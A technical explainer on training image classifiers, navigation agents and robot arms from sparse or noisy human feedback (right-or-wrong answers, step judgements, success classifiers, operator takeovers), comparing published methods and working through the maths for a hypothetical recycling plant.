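Researchers call a right-or-wrong answer bandit feedback, by analogy with a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine they played. Van der Hoeven, Fusco and Cesa-Bianchi (2021) point out in *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification* that when there are more than two classes, a learner cannot identify the true label if it is told only that its prediction was wrong.

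Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, compared the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee with full labels and with only right-or-wrong answers. They assumed that some rule in a known family labels every example correctly. With k classes, right-or-wrong answers can multiply the limit by a factor of order k, but no more. For example, suppose a new kind of item always belongs to the same one of ten classes, and the learner has no idea which. With full labels, it learns the class after at most one mistake. With right-or-wrong answers, a learner that tries the classes in random order makes 4.5 mistakes on average before it finds the right one.

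That bound applies to learners that choose some of their outputs at random. For a deterministic learner, such as a classifier that always outputs its top class, the factor can grow to order k log k. These are worst cases, and a trained classifier can already narrow down the plausible classes. But the theorem also assumes feedback on every prediction, while the plant's model gets it on fewer than one in twenty.

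Lee and colleagues' results show some sign of the same effect. They ran SAR with and without right-or-wrong answers on randomly chosen images. The answers raised its accuracy from 78.72% to 83.78% on a benchmark with ten classes, but only from 60.65% to 60.70% on one with 100 and from 39.68% to 39.82% on one with 200. However, the total number of questions stayed the same, so there were about 700 per class on the first benchmark, 70 on the second and 35 on the third, which alone could explain much of the shrinking gain.

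Some work on language models seems to suggest the opposite. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems using only the answers that an automatic checker marked wrong, each with a reward of −1. One model then solved 94.0% of the test problems at the first attempt, about the same as the 93.9% it reached with GRPO, a standard method that uses both right and wrong answers. But this model could already solve 94.5% when allowed to reason at length, so the training mostly had to bring out a skill it already had. *ExPO* (2025) states that penalties alone do not work well unless the model already gives the correct output a high probability. A classifier that names only 26% of noisy images correctly, as the frozen ResNet-18 did under one kind of noise, often fails to meet that condition.

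### The comparison with full labels

Given all this, it is surprising that Lee and colleagues report better results from right-or-wrong answers than from full labels. Their competitor was SimATTA, which learns from the full labels of a few selected images and from predictions the model is very sure of. In one comparison they equalised the cost, counting a right-or-wrong answer as one bit and a full label as the logarithm of the number of classes. With ten classes, BiTTA therefore received 3.3 answers for each of SimATTA's labels. It reached up to 32% higher accuracy. (Bits are only a stand-in for working time, which depends on how workers enter their answers.)

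When both methods learned from the same number of images, BiTTA still beat SimATTA by 4 to 8 points on the three benchmarks of damaged photographs. The paper's results on PACS do not support its claim that BiTTA "consistently outperformed" SimATTA. SimATTA was slightly ahead, with 75.80% against 75.57%, when the art paintings, cartoons and sketches arrived in turn, and it led by 77.47% to 72.18% when they arrived mixed together.

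A full label also shows whether the prediction was right, so it contains at least as much information as a right-or-wrong answer. BiTTA's lead must therefore come from how it uses its data, and Lee and colleagues note that SimATTA ignores most of the unlabelled images. They also ran SimATTA with right-or-wrong answers, which gives a better idea of how much full labels help.

| Benchmark | SimATTA, right-or-wrong answers | SimATTA, full labels | BiTTA, right-or-wrong answers |
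|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C (10 classes) | 81.09% | 83.13% | 87.20% |
| CIFAR100-C (100 classes) | 43.69% | 55.86% | 62.49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C (200 classes) | 26.06% | 33.31% | 40.85% |
| PACS, in turn (7 classes) | 62.63% | 75.80% | 75.57% |
| PACS, mixed (7 classes) | 69.21% | 77.47% | 72.18% |

When the method and the number of questions were the same, full labels always beat right-or-wrong answers, by 2 to 12 points on the damaged photographs and by 8 to 13 on PACS. BiTTA should also have been tested with full labels, but it wasn't. If a plant's workers can name the material almost as quickly as they can press "wrong", these results give the plant no reason to collect only right-or-wrong answers.

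### Replaying old answers

BiTTA uses each answer many times. If half of the judged predictions are right, each memory gains 1.5 entries per batch, and an entry stays for about 43 batches. With three updates per batch, the model trains on each answer about 128 times. This makes good use of the rater's time, but it violates the REINFORCE gradient's assumption that the model draws a new output from its current probabilities before each update.

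Suppose a worker has rejected "aluminium" for an image, and the model now gives it a probability of 0.01. If the model drew a new label each time, it would draw "aluminium" about once in a hundred draws, so the average downward push on that label's score would be very small. Zhu and colleagues show that in their own training this push is p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p does. When the program replays the stored answer instead, it uses "aluminium" every time, and the push is 1 − p, which grows towards its maximum as p falls.

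| Current probability of the rejected label | Average push when sampling afresh | Push when replaying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

If two classes both start at a probability of 0.5 and their scores are updated with 100 steps of size 0.1, the rejected label ends at about 6% with the average push from fresh samples and at about six in a billion with replay. Further replay steps would push it lower.

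Training against a rejected label has no natural stopping point, because its loss, log p, falls without limit as p approaches zero. *RIFT* (2026) proves this and also proves that the gradient with respect to p becomes infinite. The gradient with respect to the score never exceeds one in magnitude, which limits each update, but it does not shrink as p approaches zero. For a "right" answer, the loss is −log p, which cannot fall below zero, and the gradient with respect to the score shrinks to zero as p approaches one.

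Lowering a label's probability from one in a million to one in a billion does nothing useful for that image, and it can damage predictions for others because all images share the same parameters. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that, without safeguards, replaying rejected outputs eventually makes a model degenerate. The usual remedies, such as stopping early or penalising distance from the old policy, work by partly ignoring the rejected outputs, so the model learns less from them.

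Replay can cause problems even when the stored data come from a successful run. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), a language model started from the same point as an earlier run and trained on that run's stored outputs in the same order, with the same rewards and update rule, but its policy drifted away from the original. This happened partly because subtracting a baseline from the reward creates an extra push away from whichever policy produced the outputs, which cancels only when the outputs come from the current model. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) adds that replay can settle on a worse policy unless the method limits the size of its updates or reweights the stored samples.

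BiTTA limits the pushes by using a small learning rate, dropping old answers from memory, and including a self-training term that keeps supporting the model's predictions on other images. Removing self-training lowered accuracy to 58.90%, which fits this account. But Lee and colleagues did not track the probabilities of rejected labels, so runaway pushes remain only a plausible explanation.

Two simple changes would make the push fade as the rejected label's probability, p, falls. One is to multiply the push from each stored "wrong" by the label's current p, which makes it equal to the label's average contribution if the model sampled afresh. The other is to replace log p with the complementary loss, −log(1 − p), which decreases as probability moves from the rejected label to any other. The push on the rejected label's score is then p.

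In a separate test, Lee and colleagues used the complementary loss to fine-tune the model on an equal number of judged images before the stream began, then froze it. It reached 79.28% on CIFAR10-C, 20 points above BiTTA with feedback alone, so a model can learn a good deal from right-or-wrong answers without self-training. The comparison favors the fine-tuned model because it went through its judged images 150 times in advance, with settings chosen for their accuracy on the test images, which Lee and colleagues call unrealistic.

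### Is this really reinforcement learning?

A sceptic could call BiTTA supervised learning in the notation of reinforcement learning. When the rater confirms a label, the update is identical to ordinary training on a labelled image. When the two forms of prediction agree, the model trains on its own guess as if it were a label, a technique that long predates BiTTA. The notation does little to settle the question, because ordinary supervised training can also be written as reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) writes it as a policy gradient in which the true label earns a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that label, and every other label earns zero.

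The rater judges only the output the model chose, so the feedback depends on the model's prediction. In a labelled dataset, the label on an image stays the same whatever the model predicts. When the worker at the plant rejects "aluminium", the true label stays unknown. If the model had proposed "glass", the same worker would have confirmed it, and the model would have received the true label.

This is a good argument that the plant faces a bandit problem, but BiTTA leaves out exploration, the part of reinforcement learning that deals with it. Van der Hoeven and colleagues' algorithm, Gappletron, sometimes outputs a class other than its top-ranked one to test whether that class is right. It also gives more weight to feedback it was less likely to see, so feedback with a one-in-ten chance of being seen counts ten times. BiTTA always requests feedback on the model's top class, so if the true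 label ranks third, nobody can confirm it until the model has demoted the first two.

Exploring on a live belt would send some items to the wrong bin. A plant could avoid this by sorting each item under the model's top class and showing the worker another name. In the three-class example, asking "is it aluminium?" gives 1 bit on average and asking "is it steel?" gives 0.97 bits, so asking about the alternative gives almost as much information.

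The objection fully holds when there are only two classes, because rejecting one identifies the other. With more classes, the model still does not need REINFORCE to learn from a single answer. If p is the probability that the label is right, then 1 − p is the probability of the answer "wrong", so the complementary loss is the standard supervised loss for that answer. Lee and colleagues gave this loss to the competing methods but did not try it inside BiTTA, so their results do not show whether the reinforcement-learning version of the "wrong" term is better than the complementary loss.

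Reinforcement learning is harder to avoid when one judgement covers many actions. If a navigation agent takes twenty steps and a person says only that it ended in the wrong room, no individual step is labelled right or wrong.

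## Feedback on whole episodes and rewards learned from images

REVERIE, a benchmark for navigation agents, sets tasks such as going to the dining room and finding the table support closest to a tray of food. The agent looks around, moves to a nearby place it can reach, and repeats this until it decides to stop. Each attempt is an episode, and it succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the target. Wang and colleagues' *Asking Less, Adapting Better* shows a failed episode in which the agent makes a plausible wrong choice at a branching point and ends up in a different dining area. The label "failed" applies to the whole episode, including the good turns on that route.

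A navigation agent's mistakes also affect what it sees next. A wrong turn in a building changes everything the agent sees afterwards and, as *User-Feedback-Driven Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) points out, everything it learns from if it trains on its own guesses. On the sorting line, the next image is the same even if the system mislabels a can as steel.

The simplest way to share one answer among many decisions is to give each of them the same reward. The REINFORCE gradient then becomes

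∇J(θ) = E[ R · ( ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T) ) ]

where a₁ to a_T are the actions on the route, each s is what the agent knows at that step (the instruction, the current view and the history), and R is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

Suppose a route needs ten decisions, the agent gets each one right 93% of the time, and one wrong decision ruins the episode. The agent then succeeds in 48% of episodes, about the same as DUET in unfamiliar buildings. In the failed episodes, 86% of the decisions were still right, yet all of them receive −1. A wrong decision always earns −1, while a right one earns +1 slightly more often than −1, for an average of 0.04. The update is therefore in the right direction on average, but a single answer is weak evidence about any one decision.

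### Asking about episodes or about single steps

*Test-Time Adaptation for Online Vision-Language Navigation with Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) introduced FeedTTA, which uses yes-or-no feedback at the end of every episode as the reward. FeedTTA also regularises the gradient to let the agent learn quickly without losing what it already knows.

*Active Test-time Vision-Language Navigation* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents ATENA, which asks a human rater about an episode's success only when the agent was uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its action probabilities, averaged over the route, exceeded a threshold. For the other episodes, a small added network predicts success from the agent's internal state. This network learns from the rater's answers and its own predictions. With DUET in unfamiliar buildings, using the network's predictions for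 confident episodes raised ATENA's success rate from 63.70% to 68.11%.

After a success, ATENA lowers the entropy at every step, which makes the agent more decisive. After a failure it raises the entropy. To direct the push at the action the agent took, it computes the entropy of a mixture instead of the policy itself:

q = λ · (1 for the chosen action, 0 for the rest) + (1 − λ) · π

Ko and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.4. At that setting, with at least three actions to choose from, the mixture's entropy is highest when the chosen action has a probability of zero, whereas ordinary entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. A single "failed" label therefore pushes the agent towards ruling out every action it took on the route, right or wrong.

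After an episode ends, FETA, Wang and colleagues' method, uses the entropy along the route to determine whether to request feedback on one step. It divides the entropy at each step by the maximum possible at that step, then calculates the standard deviation of these normalised entropies. A high standard deviation means that the agent was confident at some steps and unsure at others. Wang and colleagues reason that such a route probably contains a few bad decisions that one answer can help to fix, whereas an agent that was unsure throughout is harder to correct. In unfamiliar buildings, FETA requests feedback if the route's standard deviation is above the 30th percentile of the last 150 routes, which is true of about 70% of routes.

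The next choice is the step. FETA picks the one with the highest entropy-gradient saliency:

G = (1 / log n) · √( Σ π(a)² · (log π(a) + H)² )

Here n is the number of available actions, H is the entropy at that step, and the sum runs over the actions. G is the size of the gradient of the normalised entropy with respect to the action scores, so it measures how sensitive the agent's uncertainty is to small changes in those scores. Four hypothetical steps with three actions each show which steps the rule ranks higher.

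| Action probabilities | Normalised entropy | Saliency G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A rule based on entropy alone would select the step with three equal probabilities for feedback, but an update that works by changing the entropy has almost no effect there. FETA selects the step at 0.80, where the agent clearly favours one action but its preference could still change.

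The rater then says whether the action at that step was helpful. The simulated rater measures progress by walking distance to the goal, and approves a stop if the agent was close enough. (People agreed with it on about 79% of a small sample of steps.) FETA updates the policy with this loss, at the chosen step only:

L = |r − p|^γ · w · H

In this formula, r is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "unhelpful", p is the probability the agent gave to the action, γ is 0.6, and w is +1 for "helpful" and −1 for "unhelpful". The first factor, which the program treats as a fixed weight, makes surprising answers count for more. At the step where p is 0.80, the weight is 0.87 for "unhelpful" and 0.38 for "helpful". If the scores are updated with a step size of one, "unhelpful" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.72 and "helpful" raises it to 0.83.

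Because entropy has a maximum, the push from "unhelpful" fades as the probabilities become equal. It cannot continue indefinitely, as the push from a stored rejected label in BiTTA can. At the step with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, REINFORCE would mostly favour the runner-up after a "wrong". FETA instead raises the score of the least likely action and slightly lowers the runner-up's, though the rater's answer supports neither choice.

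### How much the agents learned

Wang and colleagues ran all three methods with DUET on REVERIE's unfamiliar buildings and averaged the results over three random orders of the episodes. Simulated raters supplied the answers. SPL is the success rate weighted by path length, so a success by a roundabout route counts for less.

| Method | What the rater judges | Questions | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
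| No adaptation | Nothing | 0 | 46.98% | 33.73% |
| FeedTTA | Every episode | 3,522 | 53.85% | 28.66% |
| ATENA | Uncertain episodes | 2,595 | 61.95% | 42.73% |
| FETA | One step on each selected route | 2,475 | 68.33% | 50.55% |

FETA asked 30% fewer questions than FeedTTA but only 5% fewer than ATENA, so its advantage over ATENA has to come mainly from what it asks and how it uses the answers. The counts may also understate the human effort FETA needs, because a person has to understand the route around a step to say whether it helped, and that could easily take longer than checking whether the agent reached the right room.

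FeedTTA's agent succeeded more often than the unadapted agent but took less efficient routes. This could be because every step of a successful route earns +1, including detours.

However, Wang and colleagues got these figures for FeedTTA and ATENA from their own reruns, and other papers report much higher ones. Ko and colleagues report a success rate of 68.11% for ATENA with the same model and benchmark split, and Ding and colleagues list 66.49% for FeedTTA, with an SPL of 45.38%. If Ko and colleagues' figure is used, FETA's lead in success rate shrinks from 6.4 points to 0.2, though its SPL is still higher, at 50.55% compared with 45.82%.

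Tests within FETA are better evidence that the choice of step matters, because the method and the number of questions stay the same. The success rate was 57.66% when the program asked about a random step, 63.97% when it asked about the step with the highest entropy, and 68.33% when it used saliency to choose. The random version did worse than the rerun of ATENA, which learned from whole episodes, so asking about single steps is not an improvement by itself.

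An agent can also reuse feedback on a whole episode in later updates. When a new instruction arrives, Ding and colleagues' agent retrieves the stored episode with the most similar instruction and another at random, then trains on both along with the latest episode. For each episode, it compares the probability it now gives the recorded actions with the probability the original model gave them. The update weakens once that probability has risen for an episode judged good or fallen for one judged bad. This method reached the 69.84% mentioned earlier, slightly above FETA, without asking for feedback on individual steps.

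Some of the improvement needs no rater. *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each move its own credit by comparing what the agent sees afterwards with what the original policy would have expected from the available moves. The method tests each update against earlier moves with clear credit and undoes it if it does not fit. It raised DUET's success rate by 11.8 points to 58.76%, a gain more than half as large as FETA's. On REVERIE's separate test set, it reached 57.31%, ahead of the 53.58% and 54.28% that Ding and colleagues list for FeedTTA and ATENA. Anyone who plans to pay raters should compare the results of their feedback with those of a method like this, as well as with a frozen model.

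The benefit also depends heavily on the task. In R2R-CE, where the agent follows detailed directions using low-level movements, FETA raised the success rate of ETPNav, another navigation model, from 57% to 59%.

Wang and colleagues also tried FETA on a physical robot, with 20 episodes in an office and 20 in a laboratory. Success rose from 40% to 55% in the office and from 30% to 40% in the laboratory, compared with the same navigation model without adaptation. That is 19 successes instead of 14 out of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their account of the test does not say whether a person or a program judged the steps. (In simulation, FETA still beat the unadapted model with 40% of answers wrong, and it kept improving over three rounds of adaptation while ATENA got worse.)

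### Letting a classifier judge the images

A robot arm learning to push a plug into a socket makes many more decisions than a navigation agent. The robot in *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) receives ten commands a second, or 36,000 an hour, which is too many for a person to judge individually.

The usual solution is a success classifier. Before the robot practises, people label a limited set of camera images according to whether they show the finished task, and a network learns to estimate the probability that a new image shows it. During practice, the classifier estimates this probability for every frame. If it passes a threshold, the program gives the reward and ends the episode, and otherwise the robot carries on. In one version, the reward is 10 points for a success and −0.05 for every other step.

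The reward still has to reach the decisions that led to it. These systems use a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. For each step, its target is

target = r + γ · (predicted value of the next state)

with nothing added after the final step. A success raises the value of the state just before it, which in turn raises the value of the state before that. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.97, so a success 20 steps away still counts for 54% of its full value. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. This makes better use of one verdict than giving every action on the route the same reward, because the critic can learn that some states lead to success more often than others. A false success travels backwards in the same way.

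### Why most rewards can be false

Suppose the recycling plant trains an arm to pick cans off the belt and drop them in a bin. Most images show the arm reaching, missing or carrying, and only 2% show a can safely in the bin. The classifier detects 95% of the real successes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. Out of 10,000 images:

| | Images | Classifier reports success |
|---|---|---|
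| Can in the bin | 200 | 190 |
| Can not in the bin | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 |

About 72% of the rewards (490 out of 680) are false. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of successes and failures, only 5% of the classifier's reported successes would be false.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a classifier with up to 95% precision before training can still make many mistakes once the robot starts practising. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, so the drop in real successes from half the images to 2% would be enough to cause this. A new camera angle or a policy that reaches unfamiliar positions can cause more mistakes.

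False alarms also cut episodes short. At ten images a second, if each image had an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, the first would come after two seconds on average. The arm would have a 0.6% chance of going ten seconds without one. It would rarely get far enough to put a can in the bin, and it would learn to repeat whatever it had been doing when the reward arrived.

A higher threshold helps if it removes a larger share of false alarms than of real detections. With 80% detection and 0.5% false alarms, the share of rewards that are false falls from 72% to 23%. Another safeguard is to require two positive images in a row. If errors on successive images were independent, this would cut the share to 12% at the original error rates. But images a tenth of a second apart look almost identical, so glare that causes a false alarm in one will probably cause a false alarm in the next.

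### Correcting the classifier during training

Zhao and colleagues let the operator correct the classifier while the robot learns. When the classifier misses a success or detects one that did not happen, the operator enters the right answer with a foot pedal. The program adds the corrected label to the training data and retrains the classifier each time new corrections arrive. The usual alternative is to collect more images in advance with a randomly moving robot and add hand-written rules, which Zhao and colleagues found laborious and hard to scale.

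This collects labels where they are needed. As the arm improves, it reaches positions that nobody photographed beforehand, and the operator can see the classifier's mistakes there. It also depends on the operator noticing them. A missed success is fairly easy to spot because the robot keeps going after it has finished the task, but a false success may be harder to catch if the arm is close to the goal when the episode ends.

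Two kinds of robot arm learned eight tasks this way: placing bread, picking up a spoon, folding a rag, opening a cabinet, closing a bin, pushing a T-shaped block, hanging a decorative knot on a hook and inserting a USB plug. An operator first gave 20 demonstrations of each task, and training took 40 to 65 minutes. In 15 trials per task after training, Zhao and colleagues' robot closed the bin every time, compared with 93% of the time for HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also learns from demonstrations and takeovers. Zhao and colleagues' robot also hung the knot every time (0% for HIL-SERL), picked up the spoon in 87% of trials (47%) and completed the T-block task in 67% (27%).

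These results provide little evidence about the corrected classifier. Zhao and colleagues describe it as critical to all the reinforcement-learning methods they compared, but they did not test a version without it. Their robot outperformed HIL-SERL because of a different part of the system, which controls how much the robot relies on the operator's movements.

### Learning only from human confirmations

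EvoHIL asks less of the operator, who presses a button only to confirm a success. The classifier learns from those confirmations while it is in use, and several rules limit the damage it can do to its own training:

1. The program gives a reward if the operator confirms a success, or if the classifier's probability stays above 0.95 for two images in a row.
2. Only an image that the operator has confirmed becomes a positive example. Every other image becomes a provisional negative, even if the classifier itself reported a success and triggered a reward.
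3. Retraining uses five negatives for each positive, with random cropping and changes in lighting to add variety to the positives. A penalty discourages large departures from the original classifier's scores.
4. The program sets aside a quarter of the labelled images for testing. It rejects a new classifier unless its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) exceeds 92% on those images.
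5. An accepted classifier does not replace the old one outright. The parameters in use become 90% old and 10% new.

The second rule prevents the classifier from reinforcing its own mistakes. Without it, a classifier that mistook a shadow for a can in the bin could add that image to its list of successes and become more confident in the mistake each time. The gradual change protects the critic from a sudden shift in what counts as success. If the same new classifier passed the test repeatedly, it would make up half of the classifier in use after seven updates and 90% after 22. The program does not revise stored rewards, which keeps the critic's history stable but leaves old mistakes in it.

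The price is that some real successes enter the training data as failures. Zhang and colleagues write this as

Pr(confirmed | image) = q(image) · Pr(success | image)

where q is the probability that the operator confirms a success when there is one. If the operator confirms 60% of successes, a classifier that matched these labels exactly would give a certain success a score of 0.6, far below the threshold of 0.95. (The sampling and weighting used in training shift the real scores.) If q is the same for every image, the classifier can still rank them correctly. If the operator tends to miss successes in one corner of the scene, the classifier learns to undervalue that corner.

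The problem may grow as the classifier improves. Two images take a fifth of a second, which is less time than many people need to see a success and press a button. The classifier could then end the episode before the operator confirms the success, and its correct detection would become a provisional negative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the negatives contain such cases. They accept the bias because a false success ends the episode and gives the critic a wrong training signal, while the operator can still confirm a success that the classifier missed.

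To see whether the classifier kept up with change, they altered the scene twice during training on two tasks, pushing candy and stowing a medicine box. On candy pushing, the classifier's agreement with the operator's labels dipped after each change and finished at about 96%, while the original, fixed classifier fell to about 46%. On the medicine box, agreement dropped to about 65% after one change and recovered to 91%, compared with about 40% for the fixed classifier. These are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 50%. The test images came from the same collection as the training data, and both counted unconfirmed successes as failures. The figures therefore measure how well the classifier learned the operator's habits, and its accuracy on real successes could differ.

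The robot results are more direct evidence. After changing the lighting, Zhang and colleagues ran 60 trials of each method on each of six tasks, across two kinds of arm. An episode counted as a failure if a person stepped in at any point.

| Task | EvoHIL | HIL-SERL | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 100% | 50% | 87% |
| Inserting a memory module | 100% | 43% | 37% |
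| Wiping a table | 87% | 33% | 43% |
| Operating a circuit breaker | 83% | 13% | 40% |
| Pushing candy | 93% | 20% | 32% |
| Stowing a medicine box | 73% | 15% | 45% |

Much of this lead may come from other parts of EvoHIL. The system also plans short sequences of movements instead of single ones, and after the live training it learns from copies of its recordings with artificially altered lighting, which none of the competing methods received. The comparison that isolates the adaptive classifier is smaller, with 30 trials on each of two tasks. Adding the classifier raised the success rate on candy pushing by about 23 points, from 70%, and on the medicine box by about 26 points, from 47%. Each figure comes from one selected policy, and a second training run could have produced different results.

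### When the operator takes over

Both systems also let a person take control of the arm. A takeover is a judgement, since it usually means the robot was doing something wrong, and also a demonstration of what to do instead. Zhao and colleagues divide earlier methods into those that copy the person's movements and those, such as RLIF and MILE, that use the intervention itself as a signal about the robot's behaviour.

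When an operator takes over, the time is clear, but it is unclear which of the arm's actions was at fault. Suppose the plant's arm grips a can at a bad angle three seconds into an episode. The can slips at eight seconds, and the operator takes over at nine. At ten commands a second, 60 commands separate the bad grip from the takeover. If the program penalises only the last second of movement, it penalises how the arm carried the can and misses the grip. If it penalises everything since the start, it also penalises a good approach. Even an operator who sees the bad grip immediately takes time to react, so several commands would still separate the grip from the takeover.

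The timing also depends on the operator's instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed training and made the robot too reliant on help, so they wrote a procedure:

- In the first three to five episodes, the operator does the whole task.
- When the robot first goes badly off course, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out.
- If it goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in during the next episode, at the point where the error begins.
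- After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

Under these rules, the takeovers in the opening episodes are not criticism, because the robot has not yet done anything. The absence of a takeover does not mean approval either, because the operator deliberately lets some serious errors continue. Scoring every takeover as −1 and every uninterrupted step as acceptable would be wrong in both cases. The log therefore needs to include the operator's reason for stepping in, or at least the rule that applied.

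The person's movements are not always right either. Zhao and colleagues found that people moved consistently when picking up the knot but varied a good deal where the task needed precision. Their method estimates the average human action β(s) in each state s and its spread σ(s), and aims to keep the robot's action π(s) within a limit:

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s)

where κ sets how strict the limit is. When the robot strays beyond the limit, a penalty grows and pulls it back towards the human action. Where people are inconsistent, the limit is loose and the critic has more influence. On the knot task, this robot reached a steady 100% after an hour. HG-DAgger, which only imitates the operator, fell to 40% as more imperfect takeovers entered its data.

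However, this limit only addresses the quality of the operator's movements, so the bad grip would still go unidentified. The plant could borrow FETA's idea of asking about a single step. After a takeover, it would show the operator the recording and ask when things first went wrong. This would take extra time, but the answer could point to the grip six seconds earlier.

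## Dealing with wrong judgements

Workers who judge three images a minute for hours will sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose these slips are random and every judgement has the same flip rate, e. When the model's label is right, the worker produces a reward of +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e, which averages to

(1 − e) · (+1) + e · (−1) = 1 − 2e

When the label is wrong, the average reward is −(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. Random errors move the average reward closer to zero but don't change its sign if the flip rate is below 0.5. At 0.5 the answers contain no information, and above 0.5 the model learns the opposite of the truth.

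Dividing every observed reward by 1 − 2e restores the correct average. With a flip rate of 0.2, "correct" becomes +1.67 and "wrong" becomes −1.67. But the program can't tell which answers are slips, so it magnifies those too. The observed reward is always +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and its variance is 1 − (1 − 2e)². Dividing the reward by 1 − 2e divides this variance by (1 − 2e)², which gives

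variance of the corrected reward = 1 / (1 − 2e)² − 1

| Flip rate | Average reward for a right label, uncorrected | Corrected rewards | Variance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | ±1.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | ±1.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | ±1.67 | 1.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | ±2.50 | 5.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | ±5.00 | 24 |

Suppose the plant wants to estimate the average reward for one kind of prediction, such as "aluminium" for a crushed can, with a standard error of 0.25. It needs about 28 judgements at a flip rate of 0.2 and 384 at 0.4. At three judgements a minute, collecting them takes about nine minutes in the first case and more than two hours in the second, even if the workers judge nothing else.

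### Two error rates instead of one

People are often more likely to accept a wrong label than to reject a right one. Let a be the probability that a worker calls a right label "wrong", and b the probability that a worker calls a wrong label "correct". The average observed reward is then 1 − 2a for a right label and 2b − 1 for a wrong one. Both fit a single line:

average observed reward = (b − a) + (1 − a − b) · true reward

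Solving for the true reward gives the correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − (b − a)) / (1 − a − b)

Agarwal and Manwani (2020), in *Learning Multiclass Classifier Under Noisy Bandit Feedback*, prove the same result for feedback coded as 0 and 1. It requires the two rates, a and b, to add up to less than 1, so one can be above 0.5 if the other is low enough.

Suppose the workers on the sorting line reject 5% of right labels and accept 20% of wrong ones. Then b − a is 0.15 and 1 − a − b is 0.75.

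| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker presses "correct" (corrected reward +1.13) | 95% | 20% |
| Worker presses "wrong" (corrected reward −1.53) | 5% | 80% |
| Average reward before correction | +0.90 | −0.60 |
| Average reward after correction | +1.00 | −1.00 |

"Wrong" now counts for more than "correct", because workers who tend to accept labels rarely reject one by accident.

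Because the plant's classifier always outputs its top class, the offset, b − a, pushes it to become steadily more confident in whatever it already predicts. If half of the judged labels are right, the average reward should be zero, but without correction it is +0.15. The offset would do no harm on average if the model sampled its outputs from its policy. Adding the same constant to every reward would then leave the average REINFORCE update unchanged, because the extra pushes on the different classes would cancel.

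Uncorrected noise also shifts the balance from feedback towards self-training. In BiTTA, errors in the answers weaken the feedback terms, which are weighted by α, but not the self-training term. If half of the judged predictions are right, a flip rate of 0.2 has the same average effect as cutting α from 1 to 0.6. A flip rate of 0.4 has the same average effect as cutting it to 0.2, so the model learns mostly from its own predictions.

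The loss is larger when most of the judged predictions are wrong, which is likely if the program selects the hardest images. If only 25 of 100 judged predictions are right and the flip rate is 0.2, workers confirm 20 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so 43% of the entries in BiTTA's memory of right predictions are false. BiTTA averages its two memories separately, so this small memory has as much influence as the larger, more accurate memory of rejections. The feedback shrinks to 0.49 of its proper strength instead of 0.6, and dividing by 1 − 2e no longer restores it. A program that uses the correction should instead add up the corrected rewards over all judged images.

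### Measuring the error rates

The plant can estimate a and b by mixing check items into the workers' queue, using objects whose material someone has already confirmed with a magnet or a laboratory test. The share of right labels that workers reject estimates a, and the share of wrong labels they accept estimates b. The wrong labels should be ones the model would plausibly give. Almost anyone would reject "glass" for a steel can, so a test made of such labels would make b look far too low. The check items should also be about as hard as the ones the selection rule normally picks, and workers should not know which items are checks.

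If one judgement in ten is a check, an eight-hour shift provides 144 checks. If half of them are on wrong labels and the true b is 0.2, the estimate will usually fall between about 0.11 and 0.29. That is good enough when errors are rare, but the correction becomes more sensitive to errors in the estimates as a + b approaches 1. If both rates are really 0.40 and the plant estimates them at 0.45, it divides by 0.1 instead of 0.2, which makes every corrected reward twice as large as it should be.

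Agarwal and Manwani estimate the rates without check items. They train a small network on past feedback to predict the probability that the rater will answer "right" for a given image and proposed label. They assume that every class has at least one perfect example, an image that certainly belongs to it. For a perfect image of a 7 with the proposed label "7", every "wrong" is an error, so the predicted probability of "right" is 1 − a. For the same image with the label "3", every "right" is an error, so the predicted probability is b. They look for perfect examples among the images with the highest predicted probabilities, and use the 89th percentile instead of the maximum, which may be unusually high by chance.

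This was tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a program that flipped the answers at random. The last two columns of the table below show how much the correction would stretch the rewards.

| True b and a | Estimated b and a | Proper stretch, 1 / (1 − a − b) | Stretch from the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15 | 0.172, 0.147 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.248, 0.264 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
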